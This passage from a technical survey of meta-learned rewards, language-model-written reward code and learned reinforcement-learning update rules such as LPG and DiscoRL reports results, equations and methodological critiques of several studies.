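Zou and colleagues trained the network on CartPole with poles of different lengths, sampling 10 tasks in each of 500 outer steps, and tested it on 40 new poles. A student that started from the whole network and also used its values for shaping reached the maximum return after 4 updates. A student that started from the same network but adapted without shaping, in the style of MAML, took 8 updates. Both students started from parameters learned by Zou and colleagues' method, so the comparison isolates the benefit of shaping but does not show how fast a network trained by MAML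 itself would adapt.

They also gave the potential alone to new students with random parameters. One student used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and could choose how hard to push the cart, although the potential came from tasks with only two possible pushes. This student learned much faster with shaping than without it. The potential carries over because it depends only on the state, whereas starting Q-values for two actions would have been of no use to this student. Shaping also sped up learning in random mazes, after training on 800 maps without obstacles or 4,000 with them. *HMRL* (2020), a later method of the same kind, adds a learned representation of states, and new tasks can use its shaping without its policy.

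The shaping theorem guarantees that even a bad learned potential won't change which policies are optimal in the new task, as long as the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. A trained network may not output zero there, so the user has to set those values by hand. When the potential keeps changing during training, the simple telescoping argument no longer applies, and Zou and colleagues give a separate proof for their update.

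The theorem does not guarantee faster training, and a potential learned on the wrong tasks can slow the student down. The results of Ferreira and colleagues also suggest that keeping the theorem's guarantee can slow training, since agents often learned faster with their unrestricted bonus than with the potential-based one.

### Language models that write reward code

A random change to a network's parameters carries no knowledge of the task. A language model can start from the task's description and a programmer's general knowledge, and its rewards are code that a person can read. Most systems of this kind follow the loop that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used with GPT-4:

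1. Give the model a description of the task and the environment's source code, without the reward function.
2. Ask for 16 reward functions in Python, each of which reports its separate terms as well as their total.
3. Train a policy on each function that runs.
4. Score the policies by the designer's reward and keep the best function.
5. Return that function to the model with a summary of how each term and the score changed during training, and ask for 16 revisions.

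Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, or 400 training runs per task. The resulting rewards beat the ones written by the environments' designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. When the summary in the last step left out the figures for the separate terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

This comparison disadvantaged Eureka because the settings of the learning algorithm had been tuned for the human-written rewards. But it also favored Eureka, because nobody gave the human-written rewards a further 400 trials. It measured the best score within a fixed amount of training, so a higher score might mean faster learning or better final performance.

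Later systems changed almost every step of the loop. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards and combines their members, and RF-Agent searches a tree of revisions. CARD writes one reward per round and trains on it only if that reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. RDA searches without the designer's reward and instead has a vision-language model rate images of the trained robot.

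*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests how much these changes help. It reruns Eureka and five successors on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward and the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained 4. REvolve did best overall, though RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worst, but by less than its smaller number of trained policies would suggest.

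The same study switched on 30 design choices one at a time, and only four clearly helped. These were giving the language model a history of four turns, summarising the feedback it received, scoring candidates by task success, and judging each reward by the policy from the point in training where return under that reward peaked, instead of by the final policy. Adding five simple choices to RDA produced a method that ranked above RDA and, when it used the designer's reward as its score, above REvolve. The developers had tuned the method on four of the tasks, but the ranking held on the others.

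Revision after feedback also mattered less than Eureka's results suggested. Ma and colleagues had found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32. In the 2026 runs, how 16 candidates were divided into rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks, though a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. A stronger language model may write an adequate reward for an easy task on the first attempt.

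### Searching for rewards to train language models

The same loop can produce rewards for training language models. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, used one model to write 50 reward functions for training a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card. Adding the best combination of rewards to three handwritten ones raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.609 to 0.795.

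They ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 test questions that gave the final scores, which inflates the result. Judging by their confidence interval, luck with the questions probably added only a few hundredths, much less than the gain. When they trained on five randomly drawn rewards as a control, the score fell to 0.047. They credit the feedback between rounds for the difference, but the control shows only that the choice of rewards matters. Testing the feedback would require writing fifty candidates without it and keeping the best five.

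In these searches the language model that writes the rewards never changes, so past trials help only through its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained the writer as well. Their writer is a small model that combines a few handwritten scoring rules into a formula $\phi$. If $v(\phi)$ is the validation score of a student trained on that formula, the writer's parameters $\psi$ follow the policy gradient

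$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,v(\phi)\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(\phi)\,\big].$$

The writer is thus also a reinforcement learning agent. Its action is a reward function and its return is a student's score, so training it does not require differentiating through the student.

On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, students trained on the learned reward for 100 epochs completed 91.0% of tasks, compared with 76.6% for students trained for 150 epochs on a reward for success alone. Students trained for 100 epochs on a handmade reward for the reasoning steps completed 89.1%, so most of the gain on familiar kinds of task did not require a search. The gap between the learned and handmade rewards was wider on two kinds of task left out of training, where students completed 65.0% and 56.3% respectively.

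In each of 16 rounds, the search trained $n$ candidates for 40 epochs each, for a total of $640n$ epochs. A shorter version picks a new reward every 10 epochs, continues from the best student so far, and takes $100n$ epochs. It did even better on the unfamiliar tasks, at 76.4%. Cheng and colleagues chose rewards on a validation set and reported results on separate test data, which avoids the problem in the mathematics search.

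### Shaping the reward in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on the output of a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between responses. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) added a bonus from a second, much smaller network. That network had learned from 64 kinds of task to score preferred responses above rejected ones, which took about 2 GPU-hours.

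Training with the bonus, which was added to the algorithm GRPO, reached 90% of its final reward in 150 steps, compared with 250 for the algorithm DAPO and more than 350 for PPO. These figures are weak evidence of a speed-up because each run is measured against its own final reward rather than a common target, and the comparison leaves out GRPO without the bonus. The final scores do include GRPO without the bonus. On an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4, the win rate was 90.8% with the bonus and 84.3% without it, and accuracy on competition mathematics was 53.4% with it and 44.5% without.

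Chu presents the bonus as close to potential-based and therefore safe for the optimal policy. Suppose each partial response has a potential $\Phi$. With no discounting, the bonus for a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ adds up to

$$\Phi(x,y)-\Phi(x).$$

The proof treats this as independent of the policy, but the policy generates $y$. The guarantee would hold only if every finished response had zero potential. The bonus would then be $-\Phi(x)$, the same for all responses to a prompt. GRPO scores each response relative to the average for its prompt, so this bonus would cancel out.

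The measured gains must therefore come from the part of the bonus that changes which responses score best. In effect, the small network is a second reward model. It may well be useful, but the shaping theorem does not guarantee that its mistakes will leave the best-scoring responses unchanged.

### Judging a claimed speed-up

Suppose that learning a reward costs $C$, that training a student costs $T_0$ with the baseline reward, and that it costs $T_1$ with the learned one. The learned reward saves training overall only if the number of students exceeds

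$$\frac{C}{T_0-T_1}.$$

If a reward halves the training time, it takes 80 students to make up for a search of 40 full training runs, and 800 to make up for one of 400. Search runs are often shorter than the final one, which reduces the computation needed. *MLREF* (2026), another successor to Eureka, uses 3,000 epochs per candidate and 20,000 for the final policy, so its 81 search runs take about as much training as 12 final ones. Those 81 runs include three repeats of the whole search, from which it returns the best result. Counting only the winning search would understate the training used by a factor of three.

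Often someone needs only one trained policy, so the effort of searching for a reward can't be spread over later students. A fair comparison would then let the baseline use the whole search budget for longer training, other learning rates or hand edits to the reward. Writing rewards by hand also takes effort. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error.

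The baseline's learning algorithm matters as much as its budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest learner, PPO at its default settings, for its manipulation tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. That is a sensible way to tell rewards apart, but part of a measured speed-up may disappear once somebody tunes the learner, as Sorg and colleagues' conjecture about stronger agents would suggest. A convincing test would tune the learner separately for each reward, with equal effort, and count the steps until it passes a fixed score.

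That score has to come from the designer's reward, since a learned reward can rise quickly while the agent does badly at the task. A substitute judge can also give a search less accurate scores as its policies improve. In the 2026 robot study, the vision-language model's ratings differed most from the benchmark scores for the best policies, where the average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

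Even the designer's reward may need checking against the behaviour it produces. Two of the study's authors watched 67 clips of humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. They judged the movement unnatural in all nine clips that scored above 75% of the benchmark's success level. A handwritten program that made the robot hop facing backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

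## Learning the whole objective or update rule

A learned loss or update rule replaces some or all of the hand-written learning algorithm, which a learned reward leaves unchanged, so the outer loop can also correct weaknesses in the algorithm. It may also be useful more widely than a learned reward, which is specific to one task or family of tasks. PPO trains both robots and game players with the same formula, and a learned formula might do the same.

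More can also go wrong than with a learned reward. A student with a sound algorithm still learns to maximise a bad reward, but with a bad update rule it may learn nothing. The outer loop starts further from a useful rule, because a randomly initialised rule makes random changes to the student. A rule with more freedom can also overfit its training environments in more ways. Designs differ mainly in the inputs and outputs of the learned part, and these limit where else a student can use it.

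### Losses for one family of tasks

In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG, 2018), a neural network computes the student's loss from recent states, actions and episode endings, together with the policy's current action probabilities. One part of the network condenses a long stretch of steps into a summary, and another combines that summary with each of the latest steps to compute the loss. The student updates its policy to reduce this loss.

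The learned loss usually doesn't take the designer's reward as an input. The outer loop uses that reward only to score each student at the end of training, so the loss has to measure progress from the states and actions. It can't do this if the states and actions don't reveal the goal, so EPG added the reward to the inputs for a hopping robot that had to go forwards in some tasks and backwards in others.

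EPG's outer loop is an evolution strategy that scores each perturbed loss by training new students from scratch. It tests each loss on several random tasks, so that a loss does not score well just because its tasks were easy. A student trained on a random loss learns nothing, so the outer loop starts with an ordinary policy-gradient loss and gradually shifts the weight to the learned one.

On simulated robots with randomised bodies, physics or goals, students learned faster with EPG's loss than with a standard policy gradient. The loss also worked on some tasks outside the range used to evolve it. But the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that EPG works for only a small family of tasks at a time. This is partly because of the loss's inputs: a loss computed from one robot's joint angles cannot take a video game's screen as input.

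*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) used meta-gradients instead of evolution to learn a loss. Its method, ML³, can use extra information about the task in the outer loop, and the environment doesn't have to provide that information when a new student later trains on the finished loss. The learned losses were easier to optimise than the original ones, but ML³ was also meant for families of similar tasks.

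### Improving a loss through a critic

Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, wanted a loss that would work in quite different environments, so they left the state out of its inputs. For each step, the loss network in their method, MetaGenRL, takes the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time, and the student's value estimates for this state and the next. The network is an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and runs backwards through the episode so that the loss for an action can depend on later rewards. Robots have different numbers of motors, so the network first converts each action to a fixed-size summary.

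To improve the loss, the outer loop has to know whether a student's update helped. LIRPG estimated this from sampled returns. MetaGenRL uses a critic $Q_w(s,a)$, a network that the student trains in the ordinary way to estimate its return under the designer's reward. After one update on the learned loss, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta\,Q_w\big(s,\pi_{\theta'}(s)\big),\qquad \theta'=\theta-\nabla_\theta L_\eta.$$

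The critic is a differentiable function of the action, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the estimated return with respect to $\eta$, through the new action, the updated policy and the update itself. This calculation uses stored experience and does not require training a student to the end. MetaGenRL used 12 million steps in total across 20 students, while EPG had still not found a good loss after a billion steps.

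The loss network treats the value estimates as constants. Otherwise it could learn to pass on the critic's gradient, which would reproduce DDPG, a handwritten algorithm that trains the policy to maximise the critic directly.

In one test, the outer loop used LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot. New students then trained from scratch for a million steps on either LunarLander or Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot that the outer loop had never used.

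| Method | LunarLander (used in the outer loop) | Hopper (new) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 258 | 2,363 |
| RL² | 283 | 5 |
| EPG | −707 | 8 |
| PPO | 187 | 1,894 |
| DDPG/TD3 | 288 | 2,718 |

RL² did slightly better than MetaGenRL in the familiar environment but failed completely in the new one, because it learns a policy and a way of learning in the same network. MetaGenRL beat PPO in both environments but did not beat DDPG/TD3, and a MetaGenRL student has to train a critic anyway. In these tests, maximising the critic directly would have been a better way to get a good policy than using the learned loss.

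Kirsch and colleagues also removed inputs from MetaGenRL's loss. The loss still worked without the time step, but new students made no meaningful progress without the value estimates, so the loss depends on a concept that people supplied.

### Learning what to predict

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* removed that concept as well. Its student outputs a policy and a vector $y_\theta(s)$, which is a probability distribution over 30 categories that nobody has given a meaning. The update rule, called Learned Policy Gradient or LPG, is a backward LSTM. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount factor, a marker for the end of an episode, the probability of the chosen action, and the student's vectors for this state and the next. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the student's parameters change by

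$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big].$$

The first term is the policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the return. The second moves the student's vector towards its target. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\alpha_y$ sets the strength of this term. In an actor-critic algorithm, the prediction would be a value, and its target would be the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. LPG has to learn what to predict and how to use the prediction.

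This is hard to learn because the vector has no effect on behaviour until the rule uses it, and using it doesn't help until it is informative. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* stabilised the outer loop by penalising overconfident predictions and large outputs. It also chose a separate learning rate for each environment, because a single rate could be too high for one and too low for another, and the meta-gradients would then push the size of $\hat\pi$ in opposite directions.

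The training environments were toy grid worlds with fixed or random objects, and chains of states in which the first action decides a reward at the end. Students updated every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. The rule therefore had to learn to bootstrap, which means correcting a prediction using later predictions instead of waiting for the final result. It did, and the vector came to resemble a value function. Some of its entries became large near rewarding squares, and these large values spread to the surrounding squares.

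LPG outperformed A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, in most of the training environments. A version that used ordinary value estimates and learned only $\hat\pi$ did much worse, so most of LPG's advantage came from learning what to predict. Students trained with the same rule on Atari games, which the rule had never been trained on, exceeded the human score on 14 of them, but LPG was still behind A2C across the games as a whole.

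### Why a rule can work without observations

LPG could move from grids to Atari because its inputs include no observations. It uses rewards, episode endings, the probability of the student's chosen action, and a vector of 30 numbers that the student outputs, all of which are available in every environment. The student's own network, which starts from random parameters in each new environment, computes the probability and the vector from observations. LPG therefore processes the same kind of sequence in both settings. Handwritten algorithms carry over for the same reason, as the policy-gradient formula contains probabilities and returns but no pixels.

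Leaving out observations also stops the rule from memorising solutions to its training environments, but it means the rule cannot store useful facts about them. In the Key-Box world, the learned reward led students to the key because it took states as input. LPG's rule cannot represent a key, so it could only help a student learn faster from whatever reward the student happened to find.

Even with the right inputs, a learned rule can make poor updates, because larger rewards, longer episodes or slower learning can produce input sequences unlike any in the outer loop. A handwritten algorithm may also perform poorly on these sequences, but researchers have proved properties of some handwritten algorithms that hold in every environment.

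### A learned part inside a proven form

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* keeps such a proof by restricting what it learns. Mirror learning, the theory it builds on, covers algorithms that choose each new policy by

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)\big].$$

The advantage $A_{\pi_k}=Q-V$ measures how much better an action is than the current policy's average, and the drift $\mathcal{D}$ penalises moving away from the current policy. The drift must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero when the policy has not changed. Under these conditions the return never falls from one policy to the next, and the policies converge to an optimal one.

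Let $r$ here be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO's drift is

$$\max\big(0,\;[\,r-\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,]\,A\big).$$

PPO's drift function is zero while the probability ratio $r$ stays within $\epsilon$ of 1. Outside that range, it cancels any further gain from moving $r$ in the direction that the advantage $A$ favours. The learned version replaces this formula with a small neural network whose inputs are computed from $r$ and $A$. These inputs are all zero when $r=1$, and the network has no constant terms, so its output is zero there. A final step replaces negative outputs with zero. If this step is given zero slope at zero, as is usual, the network meets the conditions for a drift function whatever its parameters are.

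An evolution strategy fitted the network. The researchers then studied the shape of the fitted function and wrote a short formula with the same main features. This formula is the algorithm that gives *Discovered Policy Optimisation* its title, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results with it on simulated robots in Brax. The guarantee assumes that each update solves the maximisation exactly, but real students take a few gradient steps on noisy estimates, so a learned drift can still train a student badly. As with potential-based shaping, though, every option available to the outer loop is sound in principle.

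### Which way of learning an algorithm works best

Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding such algorithms. They trained a network directly, by evolution or, for LPG, by meta-gradients. They then trained a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first, or fitted a mathematical formula to the first network's outputs. They also had a language model, o3-mini, write the algorithm as code and revise it based on the students' results. They applied these methods to the learned drift, LPG, and learned optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter changes.

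No method did best in every case. For the drift function, the language model's algorithms did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because they were close to PPO, where the search had started. The language model also did best on a simple optimiser that used only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. On OPEN, an optimiser with about 20 inputs, the language model's code and the fitted formula both failed badly, and only neural networks could use that many inputs.

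Copying a network into another of the same size often helped a little in new environments, including for LPG, and required no further environment experience. It failed for a recurrent optimiser that runs over all of training. Fitting a formula was rarely worthwhile, although earlier researchers had expected formulas to generalise better. Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model when the inputs are few and easy to understand and there is a good algorithm to start from. Otherwise, they recommend training a network and then trying a same-size copy.

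The ranking is provisional because they ran each outer loop only once. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate for the language model's algorithms in every test environment, and this tuning used experience that the networks did not get. And o3-mini is far behind current models, which may not share its difficulty with 20 inputs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) already uses language models to evolve entire update rules as code, while keeping the policy network, optimiser and training loop fixed.

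### DiscoRL

In 2025, Oh and colleagues published DiscoRL, a much larger successor to LPG, in *Nature*. Its student has five outputs. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions, $q(s,a)$ estimates the value of an action, and $p(s,a)$ is an auxiliary prediction of the policy. The other two are vectors with no assigned meaning, $y(s)$ for the state and $z(s,a)$ for each action.

A network called the meta-network plays the part of the algorithm. It runs backwards over a short stretch of the student's outputs, rewards and episode ends, and produces the targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. The student then reduces

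$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{f\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D\big(\hat f,\,f_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ stands for the policy and each of the two vectors in turn, $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains $q$ and $p$. LPG gave a single number for the action taken, while DiscoRL gives a target for the whole policy. A second recurrent part of the meta-network carries a memory from one update to the next throughout the student's lifetime, so the rule can behave differently late in training.

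The rule learned to bootstrap, as LPG had. Changing the student's later predictions strongly affected the targets for earlier ones. The vectors also contained information about how random the policy would soon be, which an ordinary value function does not provide.

In the outer loop, a population of students trains in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. DiscoRL differentiates through 20 student updates at a time and combines the resulting meta-gradients. Those 20 updates cover a tiny fraction of a student's lifetime, which ranged from 20 million to 200 million steps. Short-horizon bias may therefore have weakened the learned rule, but evidently not enough to prevent a strong result.

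The first rule, Disco57, was learned from the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. It scored 13.86 on those games, more than any published handwritten rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. Disco57 also took less running time than MuZero, a strong algorithm that plans ahead.

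The outer loop had used the same 57 games, so the Atari score shows how well a rule can specialise. Other benchmarks test whether it generalises. With no changes to the rule, students trained with Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and were competitive on the survival game Crafter. On NetHack, a very long dungeon game, they would have placed third in a 2021 competition without handmade rewards or subtasks.

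Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, but relatively little experience. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, as much as three ordinary training runs, and it can be reused for later students in any environment. People still designed much of DiscoRL, including the student's outputs, the form of the loss and the outer loop. The strongest results are all on games with discrete actions.

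### How training environments shape the rule

The outer loop for the second rule, Disco103, also included ProcGen's 16 games and 30 three-dimensional tasks from DMLab. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are the most informative, because neither rule was trained on those benchmarks.

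The two runs differed in more than variety, though. Disco103 also used 206 students instead of 128 and nearly twice the computation. Oh and colleagues also ran discovery on grid worlds, and the resulting rule was much weaker on Atari, which is clearer evidence that the kind of environment matters. Similarly, LPG's Atari performance improved as the outer loop included more kinds of toy environment.

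Adding environments does not always help. When Kirsch and colleagues trained MetaGenRL's loss on HalfCheetah and Hopper, new students scored 18 on LunarLander. When they added two more walking robots and doubled the number of students, the score fell to −148. With LunarLander in the outer loop, students scored 258 on it when one robot was also included, but −71 when three were. Training on the extra robots may have made the small loss network favour what suits walking. When Hopper was the new environment, adding two robots barely changed the score, from 2,363 to 2,452.

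It may therefore be better to choose environments where the rule still performs poorly than simply to add more. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) does this for LPG by searching for grid worlds in which students trained by the current rule score furthest below students trained by a reference algorithm, then using those grid worlds in the outer loop. The resulting rules generalised better than LPG's original ones.

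### Independent tests of the released rule

Oh and colleagues released Disco103's parameters, so other researchers have been able to test it on small problems. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, on six tasks. The paper also presents a new rule, itself called GREMLIN, which Gaspard learned with DiscoRL's procedure on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Each figure below is the average return of five students after 4 million steps. Four of the tasks were Atari games, in which the students received the console's memory as input instead of the screen.

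| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 scored below DQN on four tasks and above it on two, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between students. The test conditions put Disco103 at a disadvantage. The shortest agent lifetime used to discover it was 20 million steps, five times as long as these runs, and its score on Qbert was still rising fast, from 327 at half a million steps to 874 at the end. Its students also sampled actions from their policies in the final test, while DQN's always took the action they rated highest. Still, a user with a small task and a small budget would face much the same conditions,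 so on this evidence DQN is the better one to try first.

GREMLIN's rule was trained on a narrow set of random games. On four new games of the same kind, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-designed tasks, it always beat the untrained rule but never beat DQN. Gaspard suggests that the random games gave the rule little training on delayed rewards, because they lasted only 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. On Acrobot, where a student has to build up momentum before it can succeed, students using GREMLIN's rule almost never succeeded in the first half million steps. But the rule was also trained on less than 1% of the experience used to find Disco57, so the choice of games may not be the main reason it fell short of DQN.

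Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied what Disco103's memory does. One test multiplied all the rewards by a constant in Catch, a tiny game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. With its memory intact, the rule trained good students for every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after each update, the rule worked only from 1 to 1,000. The memory thus seems to help the rule adjust to very small rewards in Catch, but in a small version of Breakout, the reset did not narrow the range.

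Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. When both students could store the same amount of old experience to train on, Disco103's average score after the change was 0.090 lower than DQN's. In an earlier comparison, where the amounts differed, Disco103 scored 0.516 higher. That lead came from the difference in storage rather than from the learned rule.

Disco103 was learned in single-agent environments, so a partner that is also learning poses a new difficulty. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it with partners and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a navigation task where simulated robots have to reach separate goals, a team that included a Disco103 student raised its return by 1.066 over about 131,000 training steps. To find out which agent had improved, Luo and Li paired the trained student with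 its partner's original, untrained policy. The return was 0.119 lower than when both were untrained. The student itself had become slightly worse, and the team's gain came from its partner and from behaviors that worked only for that pair.

After about a million steps, Disco103 had overtaken MAPPO in return, both with its own partner (1.83 against 1.74) and in its improvement with ten unfamiliar partners (1.38 against 1.25). But its students completed fewer tasks. They got every robot to its goal in 68% of episodes with their own partners and 46% with unfamiliar ones, while MAPPO's students did so in 95% of episodes in both cases. The reward also gives credit for getting close to the goals, and Disco103's teams had apparently learned to do that without always reaching them.

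Disco103's advantage with unfamiliar partners seemed clearer in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Its students scored 2.8 with their own partners, against 18.5 for MAPPO's, but 10.0 with ten unfamiliar partners, against 3.0 for MAPPO's. MAPPO's students had learned fixed routes and spent 28% of the time colliding with a new partner or blocking its way, compared with 13% for Disco103's.

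However, both methods' students scored lower with unfamiliar partners after training than before, by 3.4 for Disco103 and 9.8 for MAPPO. About 95% of Disco103's score came from two of the ten partners, both of which followed a handwritten program for making soup. With those two partners, an untrained student scored about 64, while Disco103's trained students scored 47 and MAPPO's 11. The programs could evidently do most of the cooking, so a student scored well by keeping out of the way. Disco103's students may have outscored MAPPO's only because they had learned less, and so had picked up fewer habits that interfered with unfamiliar partners.

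## Choosing rewards for a student when the target behaviour is known

Sometimes a teacher already knows what the student should learn to do, because somebody has solved the task or written a program that performs it well. The teacher can then calculate suitable rewards without training many students to find out which rewards work. Copying the policy into the student would be simpler, but may not be possible because the student may have a different internal structure or be a person playing an educational game.

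### The teacher's problem

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a general procedure. The teacher has the designer's reward $R_0$, a target policy $\pi^T$, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of allowed rewards, and a measure $I$ of how informative a reward is. In round $k$ the teacher picks the most informative allowed reward, and the student trains on it with its learning algorithm $L$:

$$R_k=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}} I(R\,|\,R_0,\pi^T,\pi_{k-1}),\qquad \pi_k=L(\pi_{k-1},R_k).$$

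If the measure ignores the student's current policy, the teacher can design one reward and keep it throughout.

Usually, any policy that is optimal under an allowed reward must also be optimal under the designer's reward. This condition is weaker than potential-based shaping, which preserves every optimal policy. It lets the teacher drop some of them, and so gives more freedom in choosing the rewards. The teacher may also limit how many states have a non-zero reward, so that a person can read and check the result. A third constraint keeps the new reward close to the original, which matters when each change is penalised or when an attacker wants to redirect an agent unnoticed.

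### A corridor with numbers

A corridor has four squares, with the goal just beyond the fourth. The student starts in square 1 and can move left or right. Moving left from square 1 leaves it in place. The discount factor is 0.9. The student uses Q-learning with all estimates initially zero, takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks ties at random.

Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The first episode is a random walk that takes 20 steps on average and changes only the estimate for the last move. Each later episode carries the information back one more square. The average episode lengths are 20, 13, 8, 5 and 4, so the student wastes 30 steps before it has learned the route.

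A teacher who knows the optimal values can use them as the potential for shaping, which gives these rewards:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Designed reward for right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Designed reward for left | −0.073 | −0.154 | −0.171 | −0.19 |

Moving left now immediately lowers the estimate for moving left, while the estimate for moving right stays at zero. The student therefore moves left at most once in each square and wastes at most 7 steps. For a goal $n$ moves away, the student wastes $n(n+1)(2n+1)/6$ steps on average with the goal-only reward and at most $2n-1$ with the designed one. For $n = 59$, that is about 70,000 steps on average compared with at most 117.

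### How informative a reward is

The designed reward works so well because the student doesn't have to look ahead. The thesis turns this into a measure. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ and then following the target policy for $h$ more steps. The gap $\delta_h(s,a)=Q_h(s,\pi^T(s))-Q_h(s,a)$ shows how much worse $a$ looks to a student with that horizon. Let $\delta^*(s,a)$ be the full long-run gap under the designer's reward. One version of the measure is

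$$I(R)=-\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\max\big(0,\;\delta^*(s,a)-\delta_h(s,a)\big),$$

where $a$ runs over the actions that are not optimal. The maximum is zero, which a reward reaches when every wrong action looks at least as bad over each horizon as it really is in the long run. Shaping with the optimal values reaches it, but usually puts a reward on every state.

The EXPRD algorithm uses fewer rewards by adding one rewarded state at a time, always choosing the state that most improves the measure. For a fixed set of states, finding the best reward values is a concave optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard solvers can handle.

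The main test used a 7-by-7 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at the goal. The students used Q-learning, and each result averages 40 runs. The informativeness figures use a slightly different, averaged form of the measure.

| Reward | States with a reward | Informativeness | Episodes to 95% of full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's | 1 | −0.156 | 20,570 |
| Handmade, five extra states | 6 | −0.112 | never |
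| EXPRD values on the same five states | 6 | −0.107 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, three extra states | 4 | −0.084 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, five extra states | 6 | −0.071 | 822 |
| EXPRD, all states | 49 | 0 | 90 |
| Shaping with the handmade reward's values | 49 | −0.080 | 146 |
| Shaping with the optimal values | 49 | 0 | 15 |

The handmade reward gave 1 for the right action and −1 for the others in five states, including the doorways. It likely failed because a student can step back and forth through a doorway and collect 1 on every second move. At a discount factor of 0.95, this loop is worth up to $1/(1-0.95^2)\approx10.3$, more than reaching the goal. With the same states, EXPRD's constraints prevented this fault. When EXPRD also chose the states, it picked doorways without being told to, and students learned 25 times faster than on the designer's reward.

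A reward's informativeness score only roughly predicts how fast the student learns. Two rewards with perfect scores differed sixfold in learning speed, and shaping with the handmade reward's values led to faster learning than EXPRD's five-state reward despite scoring lower.

All this required a teacher with a complete model of a small grid. In a second task, the student had to fetch a key and then reach a goal on a continuous line. The teacher calculated the reward from a coarse version with 20 positions. Q-learning students that divided the line into 100 or 200 positions learned well from the teacher's reward but learned nothing from the designer's. A student with a neural network benefited somewhat less, and the guarantee about optimal policies may not hold for such a student.

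### Widening the gap between actions

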